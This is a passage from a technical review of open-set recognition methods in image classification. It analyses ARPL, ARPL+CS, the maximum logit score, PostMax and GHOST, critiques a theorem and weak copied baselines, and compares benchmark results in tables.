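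Another weakness of the learned margin is that gradient descent on the loss can raise *R* but never lower it. Increasing *R* reduces the penalty for any image beyond the margin, and when no image lies beyond it, *R* has no effect on the loss. In the example, raising *R* from 6 to 8 would remove the penalty without moving the cat. Chen and colleagues start *R* at 1, use a weight *λ* of 0.1 and reduce the learning rate during training, which probably stops *R* from growing fast enough to make the margin irrelevant. The size of the bounded space therefore depends partly on the training schedule.

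Chen and colleagues tested each change to RPL separately, with CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown. Adding an angle term to the distance improved performance at different values of *λ*, but the results still depended strongly on that value. Replacing the squared margin with the one-sided margin made the results much less sensitive to *λ*. This stability may matter more than a small gain in AUROC when there are no unknown images for tuning *λ*.

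ARPL classified the known classes more accurately than softmax. With a 34-layer ResNet, closed-set accuracy rose from 93.1% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10, from 70.8% to 72.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 92.4% to 94.5% on Air-300. The 2020 paper, which used a different network, reported only 85.7% for softmax on Air-300, so the change in experimental set-up made a larger difference than the change of loss. Chen and colleagues released code that switches between softmax, GCPL, RPL and ARPL with one option, which makes it easier to compare the losses under the same conditions.

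### What Theorem 1 proves

Chen and colleagues support the margin with a theorem that the classification and margin losses are at their minimum together if and only if every training image from the other known classes lies within distance *R* of the reciprocal point for class *k*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the margin loss and the classification loss are both at their minimum, but a dog lies farther than *R* from the "cat" point. Because the margin loss is at its minimum, the dog lies within *R* of the "dog" point. It is then farther from the "cat" point than from the "dog" point, so the network labels it "cat". This error raises the classification loss above its minimum, which contradicts the assumption.

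The argument works if the network uses the same distance for classification and for the margin. A correctly classified dog image is farther from the "dog" point than from any other reciprocal point, so if its distance to the "dog" point is at most *R*, its distances to the other points are also at most *R*.

However, ARPL classifies with *d_e* − *d_d* and applies the margin to *d_e* alone, so this step can fail. For example, if the "dog" point is (0, 0), the "cat" point is (3, 0) and *R* = 1, a dog with the features (1, 0) has a *d_e* of 0.5 from the "dog" point and 2 from the "cat" point. The dot products are 0 and 3, so the combined distances are 0.5 and −1. The network correctly labels it "dog" with a probability of 0.82, and there is no margin penalty. But the dog's *d_e* from the "cat" point is twice the margin, so the contradiction in the proof does not arise.

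The proof also covers only one direction of the "if and only if", and the other direction is false. If all features and reciprocal points were at the origin, every distance would be 0, which is below *R*, but the network could not distinguish any classes.

Even a corrected theorem would apply only to images of known classes, although Chen and colleagues want the same bound to hold for unknown images and include them in their formula for the bounded space. Extending any result about the training loss to unknown images would require an assumption about how the network responds to them. ARPL therefore relies on the observation that unknown images tend to have short feature vectors.

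Their plots support this for digits. With MNIST as the known classes and photographs, house numbers and Japanese characters as the unknown ones, the largest distance to a reciprocal point ranged from about 14 to 17 for known images and from 1 to 13.5 for unknown ones. Chen and colleagues also show exceptions, such as a Japanese character that resembles a 3 and lies among the known digits, and they acknowledge that an unknown class very similar to a known one can produce a strong response. The assumption is less secure for larger photographs, because Cruz and colleagues found several ImageNet networks in which unknown images had longer feature vectors than known ones.

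### ARPL+CS: generating confusing samples

Chen and colleagues found that a simple generator could produce images that ARPL confused with known classes, even when the images looked quite different from those classes. ARPL+CS trains on such images, called confusing samples. It consists of a generator, a discriminator and the ARPL classifier, trained together.

The discriminator trains as in an ordinary GAN, but the generator has two aims. It tries to make images that the discriminator takes for real, and it tries to make the classifier place them at equal distances from all the reciprocal points. With *z* as the random input and *G(z)* as the generated image, it maximizes

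$$\log D(G(z))+\beta H(z),\qquad H(z)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}S_k\log S_k$$

where *D* is the discriminator's probability that the image is real, and *S_k* is the softmax of the distances *d_e* between the generated image's features and the reciprocal points. *H* is the entropy of these values divided by the number of classes *N*, and *β* is 0.1.

In the two-dimensional example, the cat at (3, 0) has distances *d_e* of 8 and 2. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002, with an entropy of 0.02. The unknown image at (0.2, 0.1) has distances of 0.725 and 0.325, which give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and an entropy of 0.67. The maximum entropy for two classes is 0.69, so the generator gains much more from images like the second one. The discriminator limits how far the generator can raise the entropy, because an image must still look like a training image to pass as real.

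Like the generator, the classifier is trained to raise this entropy, while keeping the ordinary ARPL loss for real images. The adversarial training is therefore between the generator and the discriminator.

By Chen and colleagues' own lemma, the entropy is highest whenever a generated image is equally distant from all the reciprocal points, although they say this happens when the image is close to all of them. The image at (0, 5) in the earlier example has the maximum entropy despite being far from the middle. More features allow even more freedom. With ten reciprocal points in general position in a space of 512 features, an image can move in 503 dimensions and stay equally distant from all ten. The Entropic Open-Set loss has the same problem, which Dhamija and colleagues fixed by adding a penalty on feature magnitude. ARPL+CS has no such penalty for generated images.

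Generated images can also disturb the classifier's training through batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance over the current batch. If an output averages 4 for real images and 0 for generated ones, a batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2, which is wrong for either group. ARPL+CS therefore uses separate normalization layers for real and generated images and shares the network's other weights between them.

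At test time, the system does not yet know which images are unknown, so it applies the normalization for known classes to all of them. Unknown images are therefore normalized differently from the generated images used to represent them during training. Training on those generated images can help only through the shared weights.

The last addition is focus training, which updates the classifier on known images alone after each update with generated images. This is meant to keep the classifier from devoting too much capacity to the generated images.

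Chen and colleagues tested these additions with a 34-layer ResNet trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The unknown images came from CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The last column gives the percentage of SVHN images that each method rejected at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. JCL is the earlier method by Kimin Lee and colleagues, which also trains on generated images.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | SVHN images rejected |
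|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.3 | 90.6 | 32.1 |
| GCPL | 86.4 | 91.3 | 41.4 |
| RPL | 87.1 | 92.0 | 41.9 |
| ARPL | 89.7 | 93.2 | 53.8 |
| JCL | 87.8 | 92.2 | 34.7 |
| ARPL+CS without separate normalization | 88.8 | 90.9 | 44.7 |
| ARPL+CS without focus training | 89.7 | 95.6 | 71.0 |
| ARPL+CS | 90.3 | 96.6 | 79.1 |

Without separate normalization, adding generated images lowered ARPL's AUROC on SVHN from 93.2% to 90.9%. With separate normalization, the AUROC was 95.6% without focus training and 96.6% with it. In another experiment, on MNIST, training without separate normalization eventually collapsed.

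The benefit depended on the kind of unknown image. The full method scored 3.4 points higher than ARPL when the unknowns were house numbers, but only 0.6 points higher when they came from CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues gave no standard deviations for these results, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. CIFAR-100 is closer to the usual open-set problem, because its photographs resemble the known ones and differ mainly in what they show.

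ARPL+CS may learn to reject some images of known classes. When Chen and colleagues trained it on MNIST, it also rejected SVHN house numbers, although both datasets contain the digits 0 to 9. They present this as an ability to reject images from a different domain, and they likewise counted clip art of known classes as unknown in a test on DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. Rejecting such images can be correct in out-of-distribution detection, but in open-set recognition a 7 from a house number still belongs to a known class, and a system that must read digits is wrong to reject it because it is in colour.

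## Published scores and the weak baseline behind them

In 2021, Chen and colleagues compared ARPL with most of the earlier methods in a table that makes progress since 2018 look fast. It gives the AUROC on the six small tests, in percent, averaged over five splits:

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
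| OpenMax | 98.1 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 81.7 | 79.6 | 57.6 |
| G-OpenMax | 98.4 | 89.6 | 67.5 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 58.0 |
| OSRCI | 98.8 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 58.6 |
| CROSR | 99.1 | 89.9 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| C2AE | 98.9 | 92.2 | 89.5 | 95.5 | 93.7 | 74.8 |
| RPL | 98.9 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 68.8 |
| ARPL | 99.6 | 96.3 | 90.1 | 96.5 | 94.3 | 76.2 |
| ARPL+CS | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 |

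OpenMax accounts for almost none of the improvement. It beats the softmax threshold by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by less than a point on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR+10, but is slightly behind on CIFAR+50 and TinyImageNet. Its average lead is a third of a point. These tests contain no fooling images, the inputs OpenMax rejected best in its original experiment.

The later methods have much larger leads, but their scores come from different papers, with different networks and training.

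### Scores copied from paper to paper

Neal and colleagues published the first four rows in 2018, using their own variant of G-OpenMax. Oza and Patel reused the numbers in their 2019 C2AE paper. Chen and colleagues took them from Oza and Patel for the 2020 RPL paper, and the ARPL table repeats the same averages. ARPL+CS is therefore compared with a softmax classifier that another group had trained three years earlier.

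Copied tables also contain mistakes and gaps. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) lists 86.1% for RPL on CIFAR-10, but that score belongs to RPL++, the version with an added prototype loss. It also leaves CROSR's three CIFAR entries blank, while the ARPL table fills them in. The ARPL table omits OpenHybrid, whose published scores are higher than ARPL+CS's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR+50 and TinyImageNet.

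The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of method. On CIFAR-10, RPL scored 82.7% with the small network of Neal and colleagues and 90.1% with a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with wider layers. On CIFAR+10, the same change raised RPL's score by 13.4 points, from 84.2% to 97.6%, while keeping the small network and switching from RPL to ARPL raised it by 12.3 points. The 2020 paper gives no softmax score for the Wide-ResNet on these tests, so it is unclear how much of the 90.1% is due to RPL.

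But a wider network does not always help. Vaze and colleagues list results for GFROSR, a method by Perera and colleagues (2020). Switching to a Wide-ResNet raised its AUROC from 80.7% to 83.1% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 92.8% to 91.5% on CIFAR+10.

The groups may also have drawn different classes for their five splits. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* warns that F-measures averaged over five random splits can still have a large variance.

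### How weak the softmax baseline was

Chen and colleagues had doubts about the inherited baseline because, they write, it used a hinge loss (the loss of a support vector machine), which can be difficult to optimize. For a second experiment, they trained a new baseline with cross-entropy and reported the area under the OSCR curve, using the same five splits for every method.

The OSCR area cannot exceed AUROC, so the retrained baseline's OSCR area of 83.8% on CIFAR-10 means its AUROC was at least 83.8%, not 67.7%. The next table shows the same pattern on all six tests. Its last two columns give ARPL+CS's lead over softmax in percentage points, first over the copied baseline and then over the retrained one.

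| Test | Copied softmax, AUROC | Retrained softmax, OSCR | Lead in AUROC | Lead in OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 99.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 92.8 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 83.8 | 23.3 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 90.9 | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 88.5 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 60.8 | 20.5 | 5.1 |

The two baselines may have used different splits. That could explain a difference of a few points, but it is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap on CIFAR-10, where the standard deviation across splits was below 4 points for both.

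The ranking of the methods can change too. On TinyImageNet, RPL has a higher AUROC than the copied softmax baseline, 68.8% against 57.7%, but its OSCR area is 53.2%, below the retrained softmax network's 60.8%. OSCR also penalizes wrong labels, so RPL may have scored lower because it labelled the known images poorly. On the other five tests, RPL was ahead of softmax by at most 1.4 points.

Vaze and colleagues found another cause in Neal and colleagues' released code, which trained every model for only 30 epochs (passes over the training images). When Vaze and colleagues trained a softmax network on TinyImageNet for 100 epochs, its AUROC was 68.9%, 11 points above the copied figure. Longer training may not explain the whole difference, since Neal and colleagues also used smaller images.

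Even the new baselines differ from paper to paper. Vaze and colleagues took their settings and splits from the ARPL paper but got an OSCR area of 51.4% on TinyImageNet, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 60.8%.

### Better classifiers reject better

In "Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?", Vaze and colleagues first trained an ordinary softmax classifier, ARPL and ARPL+CS on the small tests, using the same nine-layer network for all three. They then compared closed-set accuracy with AUROC and found a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

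That figure mixes datasets that differ greatly in difficulty. Digits are easy to label and to tell from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so the correlation would be high even if improving a classifier on one dataset did not improve rejection. A better test is to hold the dataset fixed and change only the training, and on TinyImageNet alone the correlation was still 0.93.

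They then took ready-made networks of several designs, all trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested them on two sets of 1,000 other classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets, it was at least 0.99 in both cases. But ResNets differ mainly in depth, so a deeper network might have improved both abilities without one causing the other.

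Vaze and colleagues offer a theoretical reason based on calibration. A perfectly calibrated classifier is correct on 70% of the images it labels with a probability of 0.7. With unlimited training data, a network that minimizes cross-entropy would be perfectly calibrated. A network with lower test error should therefore be closer to this ideal, and its low probabilities should be a more reliable warning. But calibration is defined only on images of known classes, so it doesn't constrain the probabilities that a cat-and-dog classifier gives when shown a horse.

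### What the improved training changed

The next step was to improve the plain softmax network with standard techniques from image classification. This table shows the results on TinyImageNet, in percent. All rows after the first use the largest logit as the score, and each row from the fourth on keeps the changes of the row above it.

| Training | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
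| 100 epochs, scored by MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 | 51.4 |
| Same network, scored by largest logit | 64.3 | 69.6 | 50.7 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| Stronger random distortions of the images | 79.8 | 76.6 | 67.3 |
| 600 epochs, with restarts and warm-up | 82.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 | 74.3 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3 | 84.0 | 76.1 |

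The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Warm-up starts it near zero, and a restart returns it to its initial value partway through training. Label smoothing takes part of the correct class's target of 1 and spreads it evenly over all classes. Vaze and colleagues used a very strong smoothing value of 0.9 on TinyImageNet. By the usual definition, this gives the correct class a target of 0.145 and each of the other 19 a target of 0.045. On the other five datasets, their training worked best without smoothing.

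They chose the distortions and the amount of smoothing by closed-set accuracy on held-out training images, so tuning required no unknown classes. People usually do use unknown classes to tune OpenMax and OpenGAN.

The rows also show that AUROC does not simply follow accuracy. The move to 200 epochs and a smoother schedule raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2. Label smoothing raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 4.6. It probably also changed the logits in a way that directly helps rejection.

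### The maximum logit score

Vaze and colleagues also replaced MSP with the maximum logit score (MLS):

$$s(x)=\max_k z_k$$

Unlike MSP, this score keeps the absolute level of the logits, which softmax discards. That helps if unknown images have feature vectors of smaller magnitude than known ones, since smaller features usually give smaller logits. To see why this might happen, Vaze and colleagues tracked the average feature magnitude during training on the CIFAR-10 split. It started out about equal for known and unknown images, then grew much more for the known ones.

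The cross-entropy loss explains the growth. If the correct class has the logit 2 and the others have 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the length of the feature vector doubles the logits (ignoring bias terms) and lowers the loss to 0.14, so training lengthens the features of images already classified correctly. If the correct class has the logit 0 instead, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.41 to 4.14, so training tends to shorten the features of images that are hard to classify. Vaze and colleagues expect the network to treat a new kind of object like a hard training image.

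Like ARPL's score, MLS does not bound open space risk. It also relies on unknown images having feature vectors with small norms, which is not true of every ImageNet network.

MSP's one remaining advantage over MLS is that it is better at placing mislabelled known images near the bottom of the ranking. MSP is low when an image could belong to either of two known classes, and the network often mislabels such images. In the first two rows of the TinyImageNet table, switching from MSP to MLS raised AUROC slightly but lowered the OSCR area.

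### The improved baseline against ARPL

Vaze and colleagues gave OSRCI and ARPL+CS the same kind of improved training as the plain network. The resulting AUROCs, in percent, were:

| Method, with improved training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network, MSP | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Softmax network, MLS | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
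| OSRCI | 98.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 62.6 |
| ARPL+CS | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 |

With MLS, the retrained network averaged 15.6 points higher over the six tests than the copied softmax baseline. Better training added 13.9 of those points, and switching from MSP to MLS added the other 1.7. Even with MSP, the retrained network averaged 92.8%, almost the same as the published average for ARPL+CS (93.0%).

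ARPL+CS also improved with better training on every test except MNIST. Its new average differs from MLS's by 0.03 points, far less than the variation between splits. MLS is also a closer comparison than MSP, because ARPL's own score is a form of MLS. Reciprocal points and confusing samples gave no visible benefit over MLS on these tests, and ARPL+CS took 7.5 hours per split to train on TinyImageNet, compared with 2.5 for the MLS baseline.

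OSRCI did worse than the plain softmax network on all six tests, by 20 points on TinyImageNet. In the original comparison by Neal and colleagues, its generated images had given it a small lead on every test. Vaze and colleagues improved only the final classifier, so a better image generator might recover some of the difference.

OpenHybrid is the main exception, as its published 95.0% on CIFAR-10 is still above the 93.6% of MLS. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its results in their set-up, probably because Zhang and colleagues had trained it for 10,000 epochs with much larger batches. The density model may contribute to the higher score, but long training is just as plausible an explanation.

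### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues also criticised the tests themselves. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell Labradors from British Shorthair cats, and then sees a poodle. The poodle is unknown if the classes are breeds but known if they are species, and two classes are too few to show which is meant. The four or six known classes in the CIFAR tests leave a similar ambiguity. A network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries may reject a porcupine because it is a new kind of object, or because the photograph has unfamiliar colours.

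Their alternative, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, has three fine-grained datasets, in each of which all classes differ in the same way. When the known classes are 100 bird species, for example, there is little doubt that a new class means another species. A fourth dataset uses the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as the known classes. Vaze (2022), in *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, describes the aim as separating new kinds of objects from other changes, such as random noise in place of a photograph.

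Each dataset has an easy and a hard set of unknown classes, which differ in their similarity to the known ones:

- For birds, annotators had marked 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species gets a vector of how often each attribute occurs, and an unknown species is hard if its vector is close to that of some known species.
- For cars, the class names give the similarity. An unknown car that shares only its make with a known one is easy. One that shares make and model is hard, even if only the year differs.
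- For aircraft, an easy class comes from a manufacturer that is absent from training. Hard classes share a manufacturer or even a family with a known class, as the Airbus A330-200 and A330-300 do.
- For ImageNet, similarity depends on distance in WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "elephant" sits below "mammal". The benchmark adds up each unknown class's distances to all 1,000 known classes.

Unlike the other rules, the ImageNet rule rates an unknown class's difficulty by its total distance from the known classes. This may matter because an unknown class with one very close relative among the known classes can still count as easy if most of the others are far away. The rule for birds considers only the closest known species.

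Vaze and colleagues compared MLS and ARPL on a ResNet-50. They left out ARPL+CS because it took too much compute to train at this scale. For the fine-grained datasets they started from a network pretrained without labels on photographs of places, because ImageNet contains some of the birds, cars and aircraft that should be unknown. The table shows OSCR areas in percent. For birds and aircraft, "Hard" includes a medium group.

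| Dataset | Known classes | Unknown classes, easy / hard | ARPL, easy / hard | MLS, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 100 | 32 / 68 | 76.0 / 69.6 | 79.8 / 73.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 98 | 76 / 22 | 92.8 / 82.3 | 92.2 / 81.1 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 20 / 30 | 83.3 / 74.9 | 86.8 / 79.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 66.3 / 63.0 | 67.0 / 63.4 |

They describe the two methods as comparable, which is fair for cars and ImageNet, but MLS led by 3.5 to 4.9 points on birds and aircraft.

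The hard splits lowered AUROC by 8 to 9 points on birds and by 5 to 6 on ImageNet. Raising the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6. Openness is calculated from the number of classes and not their similarity, so by that measure the added classes should have lowered AUROC more than the hard splits did.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose a more general explanation for why logit-based scores work. They argue that these scores detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained on cats and dogs has learned to respond to whiskers, paws and floppy ears. A lorry has none of these, so all the logits stay low, but nothing in the network responds to its wheels as something new.

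*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses this vocabulary and treats MSP as one of several familiarity scores, which rank test images by how likely they are to belong to one of the known classes.

The hypothesis fits the link between accuracy and rejection. A better classifier has learned more features of its known classes and responds to them more strongly, which widens the gap to images that lack them. The hypothesis also predicts that a system trained on dogs but not horses will accept a photograph of both, because the dog produces a high logit. Conversely, the system may reject a dog in thick fog because too few familiar features are visible. Better closed-set training might help with the fog, but it doesn't train the network to detect the horse.

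### Where accuracy and rejection come apart

Some results do not fit the idea that accuracy on known classes is enough for open-set recognition. The largest gap is in the RPL experiments on aircraft photographs, where RPL without its margin loss labelled the known aircraft about as accurately as GCPL, the prototype method, but had an AUROC 14.5 points lower.

On ImageNet, ARPL had slightly lower accuracy than the softmax network (78.2% against 78.8%) but a higher AUROC on both the easy split (79.3% against 78.7%) and the hard one (74.0% against 72.8%). These results go against the trend, although the differences are small and ARPL had ten extra epochs of training.

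Vaze and colleagues report two exceptions to the trend. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, did not follow it on ImageNet. Its pretraining data included some of the "unknown" classes, so it is not a clean counterexample. The trend was also less clear among the most accurate classifiers on the small tests. AUROC is close to its maximum there, which makes any pattern hard to see, but the relationship may also weaken as accuracy approaches its limit.

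Random noise can be harder for a network to detect than unfamiliar objects, though any person would reject it at once. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and scored test images with MLS. The AUROC was 77.7% when the unknown images came from CIFAR-10 but only 73.5% when they were noise. A more accurate network raised these figures to 83.2% and 78.9%. Outlier Exposure, which trains on outside images, reached 95.7% on noise and 75.7% on CIFAR-10. Good classification seems to help most with new objects that resemble the known ones, while training on outliers seems to help most with inputs that look nothing like them.

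### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments support the finding that the copied baseline was too weak. Van den Bergh and colleagues scored an ordinary network with MSP on the ARPL paper's splits of CIFAR+10, and its AUROC was 12 points above the copied figure.

Other recent papers have changed the set-up, so their scores don't belong in the same table. *Beyond the Simplex* (2026) still uses CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, but with a ResNet-18 and only eight features per image. It does at least use the same network for cross-entropy and three prototype methods, which the comparisons of 2018 to 2021 often didn't do. Label smoothing was the change that had raised AUROC most on TinyImageNet, and *SmoothOperator* adapts it to fine-grained classes.

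In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) tested large pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, with the first six classes known and the other four unknown. They froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its features, so every score for a given network comes with the same labels and closed-set accuracy. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
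|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.1 | 65.7 | 84.5 |
| Energy | 64.6 | 70.6 | 87.5 |
| Distance to class means | 48.1 | 49.1 | 87.7 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 52.6 | 50.9 | 88.0 |

The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, which makes it a smoothed version of the largest logit. The printed formula lacks the minus sign that would make high values mean "unknown". The energy score beat MSP on every network by 3 to 5 points, which is consistent with the argument for MLS. With ResNet-50, changing only the score moved AUROC by 16.5 points while accuracy stayed the same.

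Larger, pretrained networks did not always do better either. The frozen ResNet-50 scored far below the 93.6% that Vaze and colleagues got from a small network trained from scratch, though that figure is an average over five splits and Bhatti and colleagues used one. CLIP scored much higher than the other two, but it was trained on captioned images that probably included frogs, horses, ships and lorries, the four classes meant to be unknown.

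Simple scores also remain competitive outside photography, but mostly because no method works well there. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) compared seven postprocessors, including MSP, MLS, GHOST and COSTARR, on recordings of brain activity. They treated four common seizure types as known and four rare ones as unknown. The best method, based on distance from class means, had an average AUROC of 66%, and the differences among the leading methods were no larger than the variation between training runs. When they left one of the common types out of training and treated it as unknown, every method scored between 54% and 58%.

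## Tests at ImageNet scale and with pretrained models

The Semantic Shift Benchmark treats all 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as known. As Bisgin and colleagues point out, this leaves no known unknowns for methods that train on them, and testing a new loss requires training on the full dataset, which takes a lot of compute. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) avoided both problems by dividing the 1,000 classes into known classes, known unknowns and unknown classes.

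### Protocols P1 to P3

Palechor and colleagues used the WordNet tree to build three protocols in which the known and unknown classes become progressively more alike.

| Protocol | Known classes | Known unknowns | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 (all dogs) | 67 (other four-legged animals) | 166 (no animals) |
| P2 | 30 (hunting dogs) | 31 (other hunting dogs) | 55 (other four-legged animals) |
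| P3 | 151 (animals, plants and objects) | 97 (the same mixture) | 164 (the same mixture) |

In P1, a network has to tell 116 kinds of dog apart, which is difficult, but the images it must reject don't show animals. In P2, the unknown classes are also four-legged animals, so fur doesn't distinguish them from the known classes. P3 draws all three groups from the same broad categories, which makes rejection harder, but its known classes are more varied and therefore easier to classify. P2 is small enough for researchers to tune their methods on it.

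In the first tests, Palechor and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in three ways: with softmax on the known classes alone, with an extra class for the known unknowns, and with the Entropic Open-Set loss. The table shows the correct classification rate (CCR), in percent, at a threshold that accepts 10% of unknown images as known.

| Protocol | Softmax | Extra class | Entropic Open-Set |
|---|---|---|---|
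| P1 | 54.9 | 51.9 | 66.7 |
| P2 | 44.3 | 33.9 | 47.6 |
| P3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 56.8 |

The Entropic Open-Set loss helped a lot on P1 but only slightly on P2 and P3. Both methods that used known unknowns learned to reject new photographs of those classes, but this ability transferred poorly to classes absent from training. Palechor and colleagues concluded that neither method was ready for real-world use.

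On P1, when to stop training mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Palechor and colleagues also tried a stopping rule based on the network's confidence on known classes and its uncertainty on known unknowns, both measured on validation images. The rule stopped the softmax network after 20 epochs instead of 120. CCR on P1 rose from 54.9% to 66.4%, almost the same as with the Entropic Open-Set loss after full training, while closed-set accuracy fell by about a point. But on P2, the same rule lowered the softmax network's CCR from 44.3% to 38.4%.

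### PostMax: dividing by the feature magnitude

PostMax and GHOST are postprocessors from Boult's group and its collaborators. PostMax builds on Cruz and colleagues' finding that unknown images have longer feature vectors than known ones in large modern networks. Since longer vectors tend to produce larger logits, an unknown image can get a higher maximum logit score (MLS) than a known one.

PostMax therefore divides the largest logit by the feature magnitude. It then fits a generalized Pareto distribution, the extreme-value model that C2AE also uses, to these ratios for the correctly classified training images. If Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted distribution and *F(x)* is the feature vector, the score for being known is

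$$s(x)=\Psi\left(\frac{\max_k z_k}{\lVert F(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose a known image has a largest logit of 10 and a feature magnitude of 20, while an unknown image has a largest logit of 12 and a magnitude of 40. MLS uses only the logit, so it ranks the unknown image higher. PostMax divides the logit by the magnitude, which gives 0.5 for the known image and 0.3 for the unknown one, so it ranks the unknown image lower. If the unknown image instead had a logit of 4 and a magnitude of 8, MLS would separate the two easily, but PostMax could not, because both ratios would be 0.5.

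Like OpenMax, PostMax uses extreme value theory and relies only on correctly classified training images. It drops OpenMax's class means, separate model for each class and extra "unknown" class.

The extreme-value step matters less than in OpenMax. Ψ is the same increasing function for every class, so it leaves the ranking of images unchanged, apart from possible ties. AUROC and the OSCR area therefore depend almost entirely on the division by magnitude. The Pareto fit mainly turns the ratio into a probability, which may make it easier to choose a threshold.

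PostMax also drops the bound on the accepted region. If the final layer has no constant terms, the logit of class *k* is ‖*W_k*‖‖*F(x)*‖cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the features and the class's weight vector. Dividing by ‖*F(x)*‖ leaves ‖*W_k*‖cos *θ*, which depends only on the direction of the features. If PostMax accepts an image, it therefore accepts any image whose feature vector has the same direction, whatever its length.

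The supplement to *COSTARR* compares operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), measured with a threshold fixed before the test, on several large networks. Across the 16 results listed for four networks, PostMax beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) in 15, by up to 5.2 points. COSTARR beat PostMax in all 16, by 0.7 to 4.2 points.

COSTARR, which shares three of PostMax's four authors, is based on the idea that small weights in the final layer leave some features with little effect on the logits, even though an unusual value in one of those features could reveal an unknown class. It therefore uses the features both before and after the network multiplies them by the final-layer weights, and combines them with the logit.

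### GHOST: a Gaussian for every feature

GHOST goes back to comparing each image with the mean of its predicted class. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, take the correctly classified training images of each class and compute the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of every feature. A new image gets its label *k* from the largest logit, as usual. GHOST then adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from the mean for that class, and divides the logit by the sum:

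$$s(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{|F_d(x)-\mu_{k,d}|}{\sigma_{k,d}},\qquad \gamma(x)=\frac{z_k}{s(x)}$$

A high *γ* means the image is probably known. Suppose a class has feature means of 4 and 2, standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and a logit equal to twice the first feature plus the second. An image with features (5, 2.5) has a logit of 12.5 and lies one standard deviation from each mean, so *γ* is 12.5/(1 + 1) = 6.25. An image with features (8, 0) has a higher logit, 16, but lies four standard deviations from each mean, so *γ* is only 16/(4 + 4) = 2. An unusually long feature vector can therefore raise the logit without raising the GHOST score.

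Like OpenMax, GHOST uses class means from correctly classified images and lowers an image's score the farther it is from them. It replaces OpenMax's Weibull fit with means and standard deviations. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that this makes GHOST less sensitive to mislabelled images, since a single outlier can dominate a fit to the largest distances. GHOST also doesn't require users to choose a tail size or distance measure.

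They describe GHOST as consistent with Bendale and Boult's open-set theory because its score falls with distance from the mean. The score does fall when the logit is fixed, but the logit can also grow with distance. In the example, an image at (80, 0) has a logit of 160 and a deviation of 80, so *γ* is still 2. The accepted region is bounded only if the threshold is above 2. More generally, if the logit has weights *w_d*, the threshold must exceed the largest value of |*w_d*|*σ_d* over all features. A user who needs a guarantee that the region is bounded would have to check whether enough known images score above that level.

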